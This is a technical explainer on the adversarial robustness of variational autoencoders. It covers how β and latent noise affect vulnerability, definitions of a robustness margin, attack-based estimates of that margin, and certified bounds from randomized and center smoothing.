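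To test the idea, they took a single step along the leading eigenvector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, with no further optimization. In their pictures the inputs look almost unchanged, but the reconstructions differ clearly from the originals, and more so with the larger of two step sizes. They then trained models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10, about two thirds of them below the plain VAE's value of 1. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell and it took a larger step to spoil the reconstruction. Comparing models by step size may exaggerate the benefit of a higher β, because their formula multiplies the step by the eigenvalue. A model with a larger eigenvalue would therefore also receive a larger perturbation at the same nominal step.

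Their second score, an entropy of the eigenvalues, is harder to interpret. They take a low value to mean that the encoder stretches all directions about equally, but low entropy normally means that the eigenvalues are unequal. If two eigenvalues are rescaled to sum to 1, their entropy is 0.69 when they are equal and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Their formula doesn't include this rescaling, so the score also depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues. The fall in the largest eigenvalue is better evidence that β reduces the encoder's stretching.

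Khan and Storkey attribute the stretching to regions of latent space that training leaves nearly empty. They tried to fill these regions with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and trains the model to encode each blended image as a blend of the two images' codes, and to decode that blended code back into the blended image. On both datasets, mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue without the blur that a high β causes, though they acknowledge that it may not fill every gap.

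### Why a noisier code helps

In the worked example, the shift of 0.8 was dangerous because it was eight standard deviations, whereas with a standard deviation of 0.8 it would be one. To test the effect of larger standard deviations, Camuto and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every encoder standard deviation. The larger the constant, the larger the perturbation had to be before half of the reconstructions were more than an L2 distance of 4 from the noise-free reconstruction of the original image. With larger constants, the original image also remained more probable under the decoder after maximum damage attacks and after random noise.

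They chose to vary the standard deviation instead of adding a penalty on the size of the encoder's Jacobian to the training objective, the other obvious remedy. The penalty made the VAEs worse generative models, which would have made comparisons difficult.

Wider noise in the code also pushes the decoder to learn to respond less to each unit of movement. Camuto and Willetts (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, split the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the noise, into the squared error of the average reconstruction and the variance of the reconstructions around that average. For a single latent coordinate with standard deviation 0.1 and a decoder that stretches movements by a factor of 5, the variance is (5 × 0.1)², or 0.25. If the standard deviation is fixed at 0.5 instead, the variance rises to 6.25, and training can bring it back to 0.25 only by cutting the stretch factor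 to 1.

As the noise increases, the penalty on the decoder's curvature grows faster than the penalty on its slope. Camuto and Willetts expand the variance into a series in which the squared k-th derivative of the decoder, averaged over the noise, has weight σ²ᵏ/k!, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the weight on the slope by 25 and the weight on the curvature by 625, so the decoder loses fine, rapidly varying detail first.

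They estimated the decoders' Lipschitz constants for three fixed noise standard deviations, the largest of which was 1. On a toy dataset, a single wavy curve, the estimate fell from 17.9 with the narrowest noise to 2.2 with the widest. The effect was much weaker on photographs, where the estimate fell from 2,730 to 1,790 on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, and from 137,000 to 75,000 on CelebA. The theory gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't lead to a certificate, which needs an upper bound.

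Noise in the code does not act directly on the slope of the encoder mean, so Camuto and Willetts also added noise to the input images during training. This likewise pushes the encoder mean to respond less to changes in its input. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to pixels scaled from −1 to 1 lowered the estimated Lipschitz constant of the CIFAR10 encoder from 850 to 470. Maximum damage attacks on 25 CIFAR10 images did less harm on average as the noise in either the code or the input increased, though the results for different noise levels overlapped.

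### What a larger β changes

Raising β widens the encoder's distribution without the need to set the standard deviation by hand. Camuto and colleagues found that it increases the encoder's standard deviation and also shrinks the Jacobian of the encoder mean. Both changes improve the lower bound they derived for the robustness margin. On MNIST, the margins they estimated by running attacks rose across the whole dataset as β increased, and the original images stayed probable even under large perturbations.

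They explain the wider distribution by working out which encoder would be ideal for a given decoder. For one image x, the β-VAE objective is the average over q(z|x) of

log p(x|z) + β log p(z) − β log q(z|x).

Dividing by β turns this into minus the KL divergence between q(z|x) and a distribution proportional to p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β), plus a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the ideal encoder is

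q(z|x) ∝ p(z) p(x|z)^(1/β).

When β = 1, this is the posterior, the distribution over codes given x under the prior and the decoder. A larger β gives a tempered posterior, in which the exponent 1/β flattens the likelihood, so the image constrains the code less. As β grows, the distribution approaches the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.

As a linear example, let x be a single number and z a single coordinate, and let the decoder output 5z with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The tempered posterior is then Gaussian with mean 5x/(β + 25) and variance β/(β + 25), and decoding its mean gives 25x/(β + 25).

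| β | Encoder standard deviation | Shift of the mean code per unit of input | Reconstruction as a share of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 20% |

The standard deviation rises and the slope of the encoder mean falls, as Camuto and colleagues observed in real VAEs. The last column shows the drawback. A perturbation δ passes through the same formula as the image x, so the model can't shrink its response to δ without shrinking its response to x. The linear case is too simple to show an attack, because its reconstruction never moves further than the input. Neural networks can stretch some directions far more than others, so harmful amplification can be removed before the reconstruction gets much worse.

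Camuto and colleagues offer a looser argument for why the Jacobian is smaller. They rely on an approximation from *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020), which replaces the noise in the training objective with explicit penalties. In the original formula, β multiplies the squared length of the encoder mean. Camuto and colleagues rewrite the mean as its Jacobian times the input and conclude that β penalises the Jacobian. But the mean can be short while its slope is steep in some direction other than that of the image itself, and an attacker would look for such a direction. The fall in the Jacobian was measured, so it is better supported than this explanation.

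The same approximation links the two stages of amplification. For a decoder with Gaussian outputs of standard deviation 1, Kumar and Poole find that the best covariance for the encoder's distribution is

(I + J_gᵀJ_g / β)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The encoder's distribution is narrow along the directions that the decoder stretches most and wide along those that it barely uses. A latent shift of a given length is therefore most unusual, in standard deviations, exactly where it changes the picture most. Raising β widens the distribution in every direction. The formula assumes that the decoder is nearly linear across the spread of the codes, so it is most reliable for small β.

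If β is too large, the latent noise alone scatters the reconstructions of an untouched image. With a standard deviation of 0.9 and a decoder that still stretches distances by a factor of 5, the output typically varies by 4.5, more than the attacker achieved in the worked example. A flatter decoder avoids this but loses image detail. Camuto and colleagues found that the distance containing half of the reconstructions of an unperturbed input grew with both β and the constant added to the standard deviation. Once that distance exceeds the change a user can tolerate, the model fails even without an attack.

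Kuzina and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST that even a moderate β may not protect against a targeted attack. Camuto and colleagues used untargeted attacks and measured how probable the original remained, so both results can be right.

### Which inputs are more exposed?

The Jacobians differ from one image to the next, so a single VAE can be robust for some inputs and fragile for others. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) looked for such differences between four groups labelled in CelebA: young men, old men, young women and old women. They attacked 60 training images from each group, in models with β = 1, 5 and 10. The attack altered each image, within an L-infinity limit, to move its latent distribution as far as possible. They measured the L2 distance between the reconstructions of the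 original and altered images. They made the perturbations strong enough to see because weak ones left some images undamaged and the aim was to compare groups.

Old women, the smallest group, had the largest changes, followed in the plain VAE by old men, the next smallest. Scarcity in the training data may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because women as a whole were more vulnerable than men even though CelebA contains more of them. The quality of ordinary reconstructions didn't predict the damage either. Some images of older people that the model reconstructed well changed more under attack than images of younger people that it reconstructed poorly.

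All four groups were most robust at β = 5. At β = 10, the damage was about as bad as in the plain VAE, and it was especially variable for old women. Camuto and colleagues still found improvement at β = 10 on MNIST, so the point where raising β stops helping seems to depend on the data and the model.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict gender and age, and applied them to the reconstructions before and after the attack. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

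| Group | Gender, β = 1 | Gender, β = 5 | Age, β = 1 | Age, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 95 → 63 | 93 → 82 | 67 → 45 | 65 → 68 |
| Old men | 98 → 78 | 98 → 82 | 97 → 80 | 100 → 97 |
| Young women | 98 → 73 | 97 → 93 | 90 → 62 | 92 → 88 |
| Old women | 87 → 58 | 90 → 78 | 88 → 72 | 90 → 77 |

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues emphasise the drop in age accuracy for old women, which at β = 5 is the largest among the four groups and amounts to 8 of 60 images. But at β = 1, gender accuracy fell most for young men and age accuracy fell most for young women, and at β = 5 gender accuracy fell most for old men. The distances between reconstructions are better evidence than the classifier results that old women are more exposed.

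To find out why, the researchers drew two-dimensional maps of the latent codes. The images that the attack damaged most tended to have codes at the edge of the map or among codes from several groups, while the least damaged images had neighbours from their own group. In a few examples they traced, the attack moved an old woman's code a short way into an area full of young women, and the reconstruction looked like a young woman. A small latent shift can therefore do more damage in a mixed neighbourhood, where the decoder has learned to draw different kinds of faces from nearby codes. However, these maps distort distances, and the study did not measure the encoder's or decoder's Jacobians for each group, so it is unclear which network causes the difference.

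## How can robustness be defined when the output is continuous and random?

Camuto and colleagues were the first to define robustness for VAEs in terms of a tolerance r, the distance the reconstruction may move, and the probability of staying within it. A model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ at an input x if

P( ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ r ) > ½

so the output is more likely to stay within r of where it was than to leave. For a VAE, they measure the distance from a fixed point, the reconstruction g(μ(x)) of the original image with the noise switched off. A user who wants more certainty can raise the threshold above ½.

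The robustness margin at x is the largest radius within which every perturbation leaves the model r-robust. Suppose the code has a single coordinate with standard deviation 0.1, the encoder mean moves 8 times as far as the input, and the decoder stretches distances by a factor of 5. If r = 1, the code must fall within 0.2 of its original mean, which happens 95% of the time without a perturbation. Shifting the mean by 0.2 moves it to the edge of this range and lowers the probability to the threshold of ½. This shift requires an input change of 0.2/8, so the margin is 0.025. With a threshold of 0.9, the margin would be only about 0.009.

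Barrett and colleagues call a model (r, ε)-robust to δ if the probability above is greater than the threshold ε, where 0 ≤ ε < 1. Both reconstructions contain noise, as in their version of the maximum damage attack.

Barrett and colleagues set ε to 0.5 in their experiments, which gives little protection to someone who relies on a single reconstruction. In the kitten scenario, a VAE could meet this standard and still show the receiver the attacker's payment request in almost half of all transmissions. Barrett and colleagues claim only that an attacker cannot consistently undermine such a model. If the sender encoded the same altered picture ten times, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could be up to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

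The probability also applies only if the model draws its noise after the attacker has chosen δ. If a system reused a noise vector that the attacker knew, for instance by fixing the random seed, the attacker could tailor δ to that vector.

### The noise floor

Sampling changes the reconstruction even when the image is untouched. If the tolerance r is small enough, that reconstruction falls outside it more than half of the time, and no margin exists at any radius. The noise floor is the smallest tolerance that the reconstruction of an untouched image can meet. Wider latent noise raises this floor, so too large a β can leave a VAE without a margin.

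Suppose a code has 50 coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.1, and the decoder stretches every direction by a factor of 5. The noise then typically moves the reconstruction 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5, away from g(μ(x)). With a threshold of one half, this model has no margin at r = 3 but has one at r = 4, because about 91% of the reconstructions of the untouched image then fall within the tolerance. In the definition used by Barrett and colleagues, both reconstructions contain noise, so the typical distance rises by a factor of √2 to 5. Only about 2% of pairs are within 4 of each other, so under that definition the model has no margin at r = 4.

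Camuto and colleagues give a formula for a tolerance that clears the floor:

r > √(2 Tr Σ)

where Tr Σ is the average squared distance that the noise moves the reconstruction, for a decoder that is close to linear. They call this a necessary condition, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. It uses Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative can exceed twice its average at most half of the time. In the 50-coordinate example, Tr Σ is 12.5 and the formula asks for r above 5, although r = 4 already works.

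### Movement away from what?

Xu and colleagues leave the tolerance open and ask how large the error can get. Let M be a measure of error, such as the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image. For an altered input x′, they define

T(x′) = the smallest t for which P( M(g(z)) ≤ t ) ≥ 1 − α

where z is a random code for x′ and α is the share of draws that may do worse. In their experiments α is 0.05. To estimate T for one altered image, one could decode 1,000 random codes, sort the errors from small to large and read off the 950th. The score for the model at x is the largest T(x′) over all inputs x′ that the attacker may submit. Computing this score exactly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues train and certify with an upper bound on it instead.

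Both the robustness margin and the criterion of Xu and colleagues relate a distance, a probability and the size of the perturbation. Finding the margin means fixing the distance and the probability and solving for the size of the perturbation, whereas Xu and colleagues fix the size and the probability and solve for the distance. If M were the distance from g(μ(x)), a worst-case error of at most r would mean that every permitted perturbation leaves the reconstruction within r of g(μ(x)) with probability at least 1 − α.

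In practice, the criteria differ in their reference point. A VAE that returns the same mid-grey square for every input has an unlimited margin for every r. But its mean squared error against an original of pure black and white pixels is 0.25, however the attacker alters the input. A criterion based on error therefore penalizes poor reconstruction as well as instability.

A VAE's output can also be compared with a reference other than its input. In their wireless experiments, Xu and colleagues used a VAE that predicts the channel from a base station to a device, and they compared its output with the true channel. On ordinary data, a conventionally trained model reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.79 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error of about 1.7% of the signal's squared size. A criterion based on how far the output moves would not measure whether the original prediction was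 correct.

However, a single error figure combines poor reconstruction with sensitivity to attack. A worst-case error of 0.03 could come from a blurry model that attacks barely affect or from a sharp one that they disturb badly, so a reader also needs the error on ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues report both. For a conventionally trained VAE on MNIST, the mean squared error was 0.0023 on untouched images and 0.0873 under a maximum damage attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Nearly all of the error under attack therefore came from the attack itself. The certified upper bound was 0.1426, so the true worst case lies between 0.0873 and 0.1426.

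### How much is a tolerance of 8?

Barrett and colleagues set r to 8 for MNIST. An L2 distance of 8 over 784 pixels is a large change, with a root-mean-square of 8/28, or about 0.29 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Switching 64 pixels from black to white changes an image by the same distance.

Much smaller changes can turn one digit into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Even if each of those pixels switched fully between black and white, the L2 distance would be only √20, or about 4.5. The table compares this change, on the same scales, with the tolerances and the errors that Xu and colleagues measured.

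| Change to a 784-pixel image | L2 distance | Root mean square per pixel | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction error, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.0023 |
| Tolerance of Camuto and colleagues on MNIST | 4 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| A 3 turned into a 5, at most | 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Tolerance of Barrett and colleagues | 8 | 0.29 | 0.082 |
| Error under attack, Xu and colleagues | 8.3 | 0.30 | 0.087 |

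A certificate with a tolerance of r = 8 is a valid proof, but it rules out only severe damage. A VAE could reconstruct a 3 as a 5 and still be well within that tolerance, which is also about as large as the error that an attack caused in an undefended VAE.

Lowering r does not fully solve the problem, because L2 distance doesn't track changes in meaning. If every pixel of a digit became 0.29 brighter, capped at the maximum brightness, the digit would still be legible, although the L2 distance would be close to 8. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the goldfinch was still there. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a nearly imperceptible change to a photograph of a tennis ball has a norm of 24.3, while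 a change that removes the ball has a norm of 23.2.

A better distance than L2 would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Barrett and colleagues chose L2 because earlier theory on VAEs used it and because, for a decoder with Gaussian outputs, the squared L2 distance determines the log-probability of the image. Anyone applying the definition still has to look at reconstructions at a distance r and decide whether they are acceptable for the task.

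The limit on the input has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits and searched for changes, within an L-infinity limit, that would make people read a different digit. They counted a change as successful when at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, the largest that Xu and colleagues used on MNIST, an automated search succeeded for 21% of the digits and hand editing for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, these rose to 37% and 88%.

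When the altered image shows a new digit, a faithful VAE should reconstruct the new digit. All of the criteria above would count that reconstruction as damage, and a VAE that kept producing the old digit would pass. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar fault in a certified classifier. The proof covered 87% of test images for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but the classifier's labels matched people's on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those edited by hand. A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the changes inside it preserve what the picture shows.

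### Estimating a margin by attack

For a trained VAE there is usually no direct way to compute the margin, so researchers estimate it with maximum damage attacks. Camuto and colleagues devised the procedure, and Barrett and colleagues use it in this form:

1. Choose a large starting radius R.
2. Run several attacks from random starting points, each limited to perturbations of L2 norm at most R.
3. For each perturbation found, draw many pairs of codes, one for the altered image and one for the original. Decode them and count the share of pairs whose reconstructions are within r of each other.
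4. If the share is above ε for every attack, report R as the margin. Otherwise reduce R by a small step and start again. If R reaches zero, report that the model has no margin.

Apart from sampling error in the count, a successful attack shows that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used. A failed attack shows only that this search found nothing, yet the procedure stops at the first radius where all the attacks fail. If they get stuck at a radius of 5, the procedure never looks for the perturbation of norm 2 that would have broken the model. In practice the estimate is therefore optimistic and is not a certificate. As Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, it equals the true margin only if the optimizer always finds the worst perturbation and the number of samples is unlimited. The steps in R also add a small rounding error.

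How optimistic an attack-based estimate of robustness is depends on the attack. Ramanaik and colleagues built a stronger attack for networks in which the gradient fades as it propagates back to the input. It maximizes the change in the output multiplied by the sum of the changes at all the intermediate layers. Where the gradient of the output has almost vanished, the layers closer to the input still provide a usable gradient, and the multiplication gives their gradients more weight as the damage to the output grows. On NVAE, this attack raised the distortion of the output by 38% to 57% compared with older attacks. On an undefended β-VAE, where the gradients faded less, it did about as well as the best older attack.

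These experiments used one perturbation for many images, so their results do not translate directly into margins for single inputs. As a rough guide, if damage grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, an attack that does 50% more damage reaches the tolerance at a smaller radius and reduces the estimated margin by a third. The error in this estimate also differs between models, so comparing two VAEs by their estimated margins is fair only if the attack works equally well on both.

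Barrett and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the margin from the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, every margin they estimated by attack was larger than this bound, often much larger. The true margin lies between the two, so only the proved bound is safe to rely on.

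## What guarantees can be drawn from random noise?

A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation up to a given size, and random noise makes such a proof easier. If a model's result depends on Gaussian noise and an attacker moves the centre of that noise slightly, the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so no result can become much more or less likely, however irregular the networks are. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used this fact to certify classifiers, and Camuto and colleagues adapted the argument to the noise that a VAE adds to its latent code.

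### How much a shift can change a probability

A point drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction falls in an arbitrary region A with probability p. If an attacker shifts the Gaussian by a vector δ, that probability can drop. The size of the drop depends on the shape of A, so the proof requires finding the shape with the largest drop.

When a Gaussian shifts by δ, the ratio of its new density to its original density rises steadily in the direction of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the region that loses the most probability consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space, which is everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

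For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the old centre. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 because 95% of draws fall below 1.645. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of the half-space falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

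Every other region that started with probability p keeps at least this much probability after the shift. If p is 0.95, a shift of half a standard deviation leaves at least 0.87, and a shift of a whole standard deviation leaves at least 0.74. The probability stays above one half as long as the shift is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 1.645σ when p is 0.95.

Cohen and colleagues apply the formula to a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability p under the noise, no perturbation with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The proof uses no other fact about the underlying classifier. A larger radius cannot be justified from p alone, because a classifier whose boundary is that of the half-space would change its label just beyond that radius. Cullen and colleagues report that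 this worst-case argument has performed better than earlier derivations from differential privacy and Rényi divergence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that smoothing can certify the average of any bounded function of the noisy input, not only the probability of a label.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the classifier and used a lower confidence limit for p, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly, and for 49% the correct label was also certified against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. With the standard deviation raised to 1, it labelled only 44% correctly, but for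 12% the correct label was certified up to a norm of 3. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if a classifier always returned the same label, 100,000 samples could certify a radius of only about four standard deviations of the noise.

### Using the noise in the latent code

A VAE already samples its latent code from a Gaussian, so Camuto and colleagues did not have to add any noise. They derived a lower bound on the robustness margin for a threshold of one half. The derivation has five steps:

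1. Let A be the set of latent codes whose reconstructions lie within the tolerance r of the noise-free reconstruction g(μ(x)), and let p be the probability that a code for the untouched image falls in A. This probability must be above one half.
2. Suppose an attack shifts the mean code by a vector v. If every coordinate had the same standard deviation σ, the code would still fall in A more than half of the time as long as ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).
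3. The standard deviations usually differ. A shift of a given length does the most damage along the coordinate with the least noise, so using the smallest standard deviation, σ_min, covers the worst case.
4. For a small perturbation δ, the shift v is about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the encoder mean. Its length is at most ‖J‖_F ‖δ‖. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J.
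5. The reconstruction therefore stays within r more often than not as long as ‖J‖_F ‖δ‖ < σ_min Φ⁻¹(p).

Dividing by the Frobenius norm gives

margin ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖_F + higher-order terms.

For example, if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, p is 0.95 and the Frobenius norm is 2, the bound is 0.1 × 1.645 / 2, or about 0.08. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 0.003, less than one step on a 256-level scale.

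The decoder affects the bound only through p, which anyone with the model can estimate by sampling. The same argument works for a threshold ε above one half, with Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(ε) in place of Φ⁻¹(p). Requiring the reconstruction to stay within r 90% of the time reduces the bound in the example from 0.08 to about 0.02.

### How cautious is the bound?

The bound allows for the worst possible decoder, so it usually understates the margin of a real one. For the earlier VAE with a one-coordinate code of standard deviation 0.1, an encoder that stretches distances by 8, a decoder that stretches them by 5, and a tolerance of 1, the true margin is 0.025 and the bound gives 0.021. The gap is wider for a code of 50 coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.1, the same decoder stretch and a tolerance of 4. The bound then allows the mean code to move by about 0.13, although it could move by about 0.38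 before half of the reconstructions exceeded the tolerance. The gap arises because the acceptable codes form a ball around the original mean, while the proof has to cover the case where they form a half-space.

The Frobenius norm makes the bound even more conservative. Only the largest singular value of J limits how far a perturbation can move the code, but the Frobenius norm combines all of them. If an encoder stretched 20 directions by a factor of 2 each, its Frobenius norm would be 8.9, and the bound would be about 4.5 times smaller than necessary.

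More latent noise raises the bound if p stays fixed, but it also lowers p, so it does not always make a VAE more robust. In the one-coordinate example, doubling the standard deviation to 0.2 reduces the bound from 0.021 to 0.012, and halving it to 0.05 raises the bound to 0.024. With a smooth decoder that stays the same, extra noise only uses up the tolerance. Noise can help if the decoder has small regions of bad codes near the mean, because a shift towards one of them then spoils only some of the draws. It can also help during training, by flattening the decoder.

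### Why it is not yet a certificate

The theorem sets no limit on the higher-order terms, which come from treating the encoder mean as linear around the image and vanish only as the perturbation shrinks to zero. Camuto and colleagues note an exception for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, so the higher-order terms are zero if no unit in the encoder mean can switch within the radius given by the bound.

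If a unit does switch, the bound can be wrong. Suppose the encoder mean moves twice as far as the input for the first 0.03 of the perturbation, and ten times as far after that. In the numerical example, the code could safely move by 0.1645, which gave a margin of 0.08. The first 0.03 moves the code by 0.06, and about 0.01 more moves it by the remaining 0.1045. The guarantee therefore holds only up to about 0.04, half the stated margin. A full certificate would require a proof that no unit switches within the radius, or a limit on the encoder's slope that holds across the whole region.

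The theorem also assumes that a perturbation changes only the encoder mean, which Barrett and colleagues cite as a limitation. In the one-coordinate example, an attacker who raised the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce p from 95% to 68% without moving the mean. Camuto and colleagues defend the assumption with their finding that attacks cause most of their damage by changing the mean. They also point out that the assumption holds exactly if a VAE uses the same standard deviation for every input, which usually doesn't reduce quality much.

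The theorem treats p as known, so sampling error must be accounted for separately. If 950 of 1,000 decoded codes stay within r, the estimate of p is 0.95, but a 99.9% lower confidence limit is only about 0.92. Using that limit reduces the example's bound from 0.08 to 0.07.

To test the bound, Camuto and colleagues compared it with margins estimated by maximum damage attacks, using 25 inputs and five separately trained networks. They left the higher-order terms out of the bound but let the attacks change both the mean and the standard deviation. The bound was fairly close to the estimated margins and rose almost in proportion to them, so it is convenient for comparing models. But attacks can overestimate the true margin, so the comparison could miss cases where the true margin was smaller than the bound.

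In a further experiment, the bound increased with β on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. The tolerance r was chosen so that p was 0.9. A noisier model needs a larger r to reach the same p, so part of the apparent gain may come from a looser tolerance.

### Adding noise to the image instead

If the noise is added to the pixels, a perturbation shifts the noise directly, so the proof needs no approximation of the encoder. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) presents a method of this kind for models that return images or other complex outputs. The method requires only a way to measure the distance between two outputs.

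Center smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs, and returns the centre of that ball as the new output. This is less simple than averaging the outputs, but a few extreme outputs could move an average a long way, and they have no effect on a ball that leaves them out.

Let c be the smoothed output for the original image x. Suppose that a ball of radius R around c holds more than half of the noisy outputs for every altered image within distance ε₁ of x. Let c′ be the smoothed output for one of these altered images. By definition, c′ is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the noisy outputs for that image, so this ball has a radius of at most R. Since the first ball holds more than half of the same outputs, the two balls must overlap, and c and c′ can be at most 2R apart.

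The formula for a shifted Gaussian gives the size of R. If the ball around c contains a share Φ(ε₁/σ) of the outputs for the original image, a shift of length ε₁ can reduce that share to no less than one half. The required share is 84% when ε₁ equals σ and 97.7% when it is 2σ.

This already gives a kind of robustness margin for a VAE with noise added to its input, because more than half of its reconstructions stay within R of a fixed image under any permitted perturbation. The last step doubles the radius and is needed only to compare one smoothed output with another.

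In practice, Kumar and Goldstein use samples, with these default settings:

1. Run the model on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others as the smoothed output.
2. Run it on 10,000 new copies to check that the ball around the chosen output holds close to half of the results. If it does not, return no answer.
3. Run it on another 1,000,000 noisy copies and measure how far each result is from the chosen output.
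4. Find the distance R̂ that a sufficient share of these results do not exceed. For perturbations of up to 2σ, the share is about 98.5%, slightly above the theoretical 97.7% to allow for sampling error.
5. Certify that no permitted perturbation moves the smoothed output by more than 3R̂.

The multiplier is 3 instead of 2 because the ball around the output chosen in step 1 may have up to twice the smallest possible radius. The certificate holds with at least 99% probability. With these settings, it can cover perturbations up to about 2.8 times the noise level, because beyond that the share required in step 4 would exceed 100%.

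Certifying one input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card. Even without a certificate, each smoothed output requires 20,000 runs of the model, while a plain VAE needs only one. Step 1 also compares every output with every other, which takes about 100 million comparisons for 10,000 outputs. For large images, Kumar and Goldstein consider only about 30 candidates for the centre, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 300,000.

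### What center smoothing certified

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on convolutional autoencoders with 256 latent values, trained on noisy images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They certified 50 random test images against perturbations with L2 norms from 0.2 to 1. The smoothed outputs differed from the original model's by much less than the certified distance, so smoothing itself did little damage. Training on noisy images improved both the certificates and the smoothed outputs.

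Most of these results use total variation distance, which subtracts one image from the other and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the result. This distance is zero if one image is a uniformly brighter copy of the other, so it avoids one fault of L2 distance.

Kumar and Goldstein also certified L2 distances, which are easier to relate to the tolerances used for VAEs. Their baseline was a known bound for models that average their outputs. With perturbations of twice the noise level, this bound allows the output to move by up to 19.04 on MNIST and 37.69 on CIFAR-10. Center smoothing gave smaller limits at every perturbation size they tested.

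But the baseline is weak. Both figures are 68% of the largest possible distance between two images, and 19.04 is more than twice the tolerance of 8 that Barrett and colleagues used on MNIST. An MNIST certificate can therefore exceed the baseline and still allow one digit to become another.

The autoencoders in these tests had deterministic latent codes. The method would also work for a VAE, because Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for random functions as well as deterministic ones. However, the latent noise would scatter the reconstructions, and the ball in step 4 would have to be large enough to hold 98.5% of them.

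In a test closer to a VAE's decoder, Kumar and Goldstein smoothed BigGAN, a network that generates images from 128 latent numbers. The perturbations changed these numbers by an L2 distance of 0.01 to 0.05. They compared the images using a perceptual distance computed from another network's internal features. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which raises the multiplier in the certificate from 3 to 10. The smoothed images looked much like the originals, but the certified distance grew faster with the size of the perturbation than in the other experiments. A certificate like this would cover only a VAE's decoder, and an attacker who changes the pixels might move the code much further than 0.05.

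Such a latent radius cannot be compared directly with a radius in pixels. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes the same point about sound, where adding noise to a waveform, its frequency features or an embedding produces three valid guarantees that cannot be compared with one another. If a system then clips the noisy values back into the valid range, the certificate applies to the model with the clipping included.

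### Later certificates for encoders

Someone who stores codes or passes them to a classifier may need a guarantee for the code itself. To provide one, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) combined two kinds of smoothing in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*. Center smoothing bounds how far the code of a face can move when an attribute such as skin tone changes. Randomized smoothing then gives the radius within which a classifier keeps its label. If the bound is smaller than the radius, the label cannot change. Each step has a small probability of error, so the guarantee can fail with a probability of up to the sum of the two.

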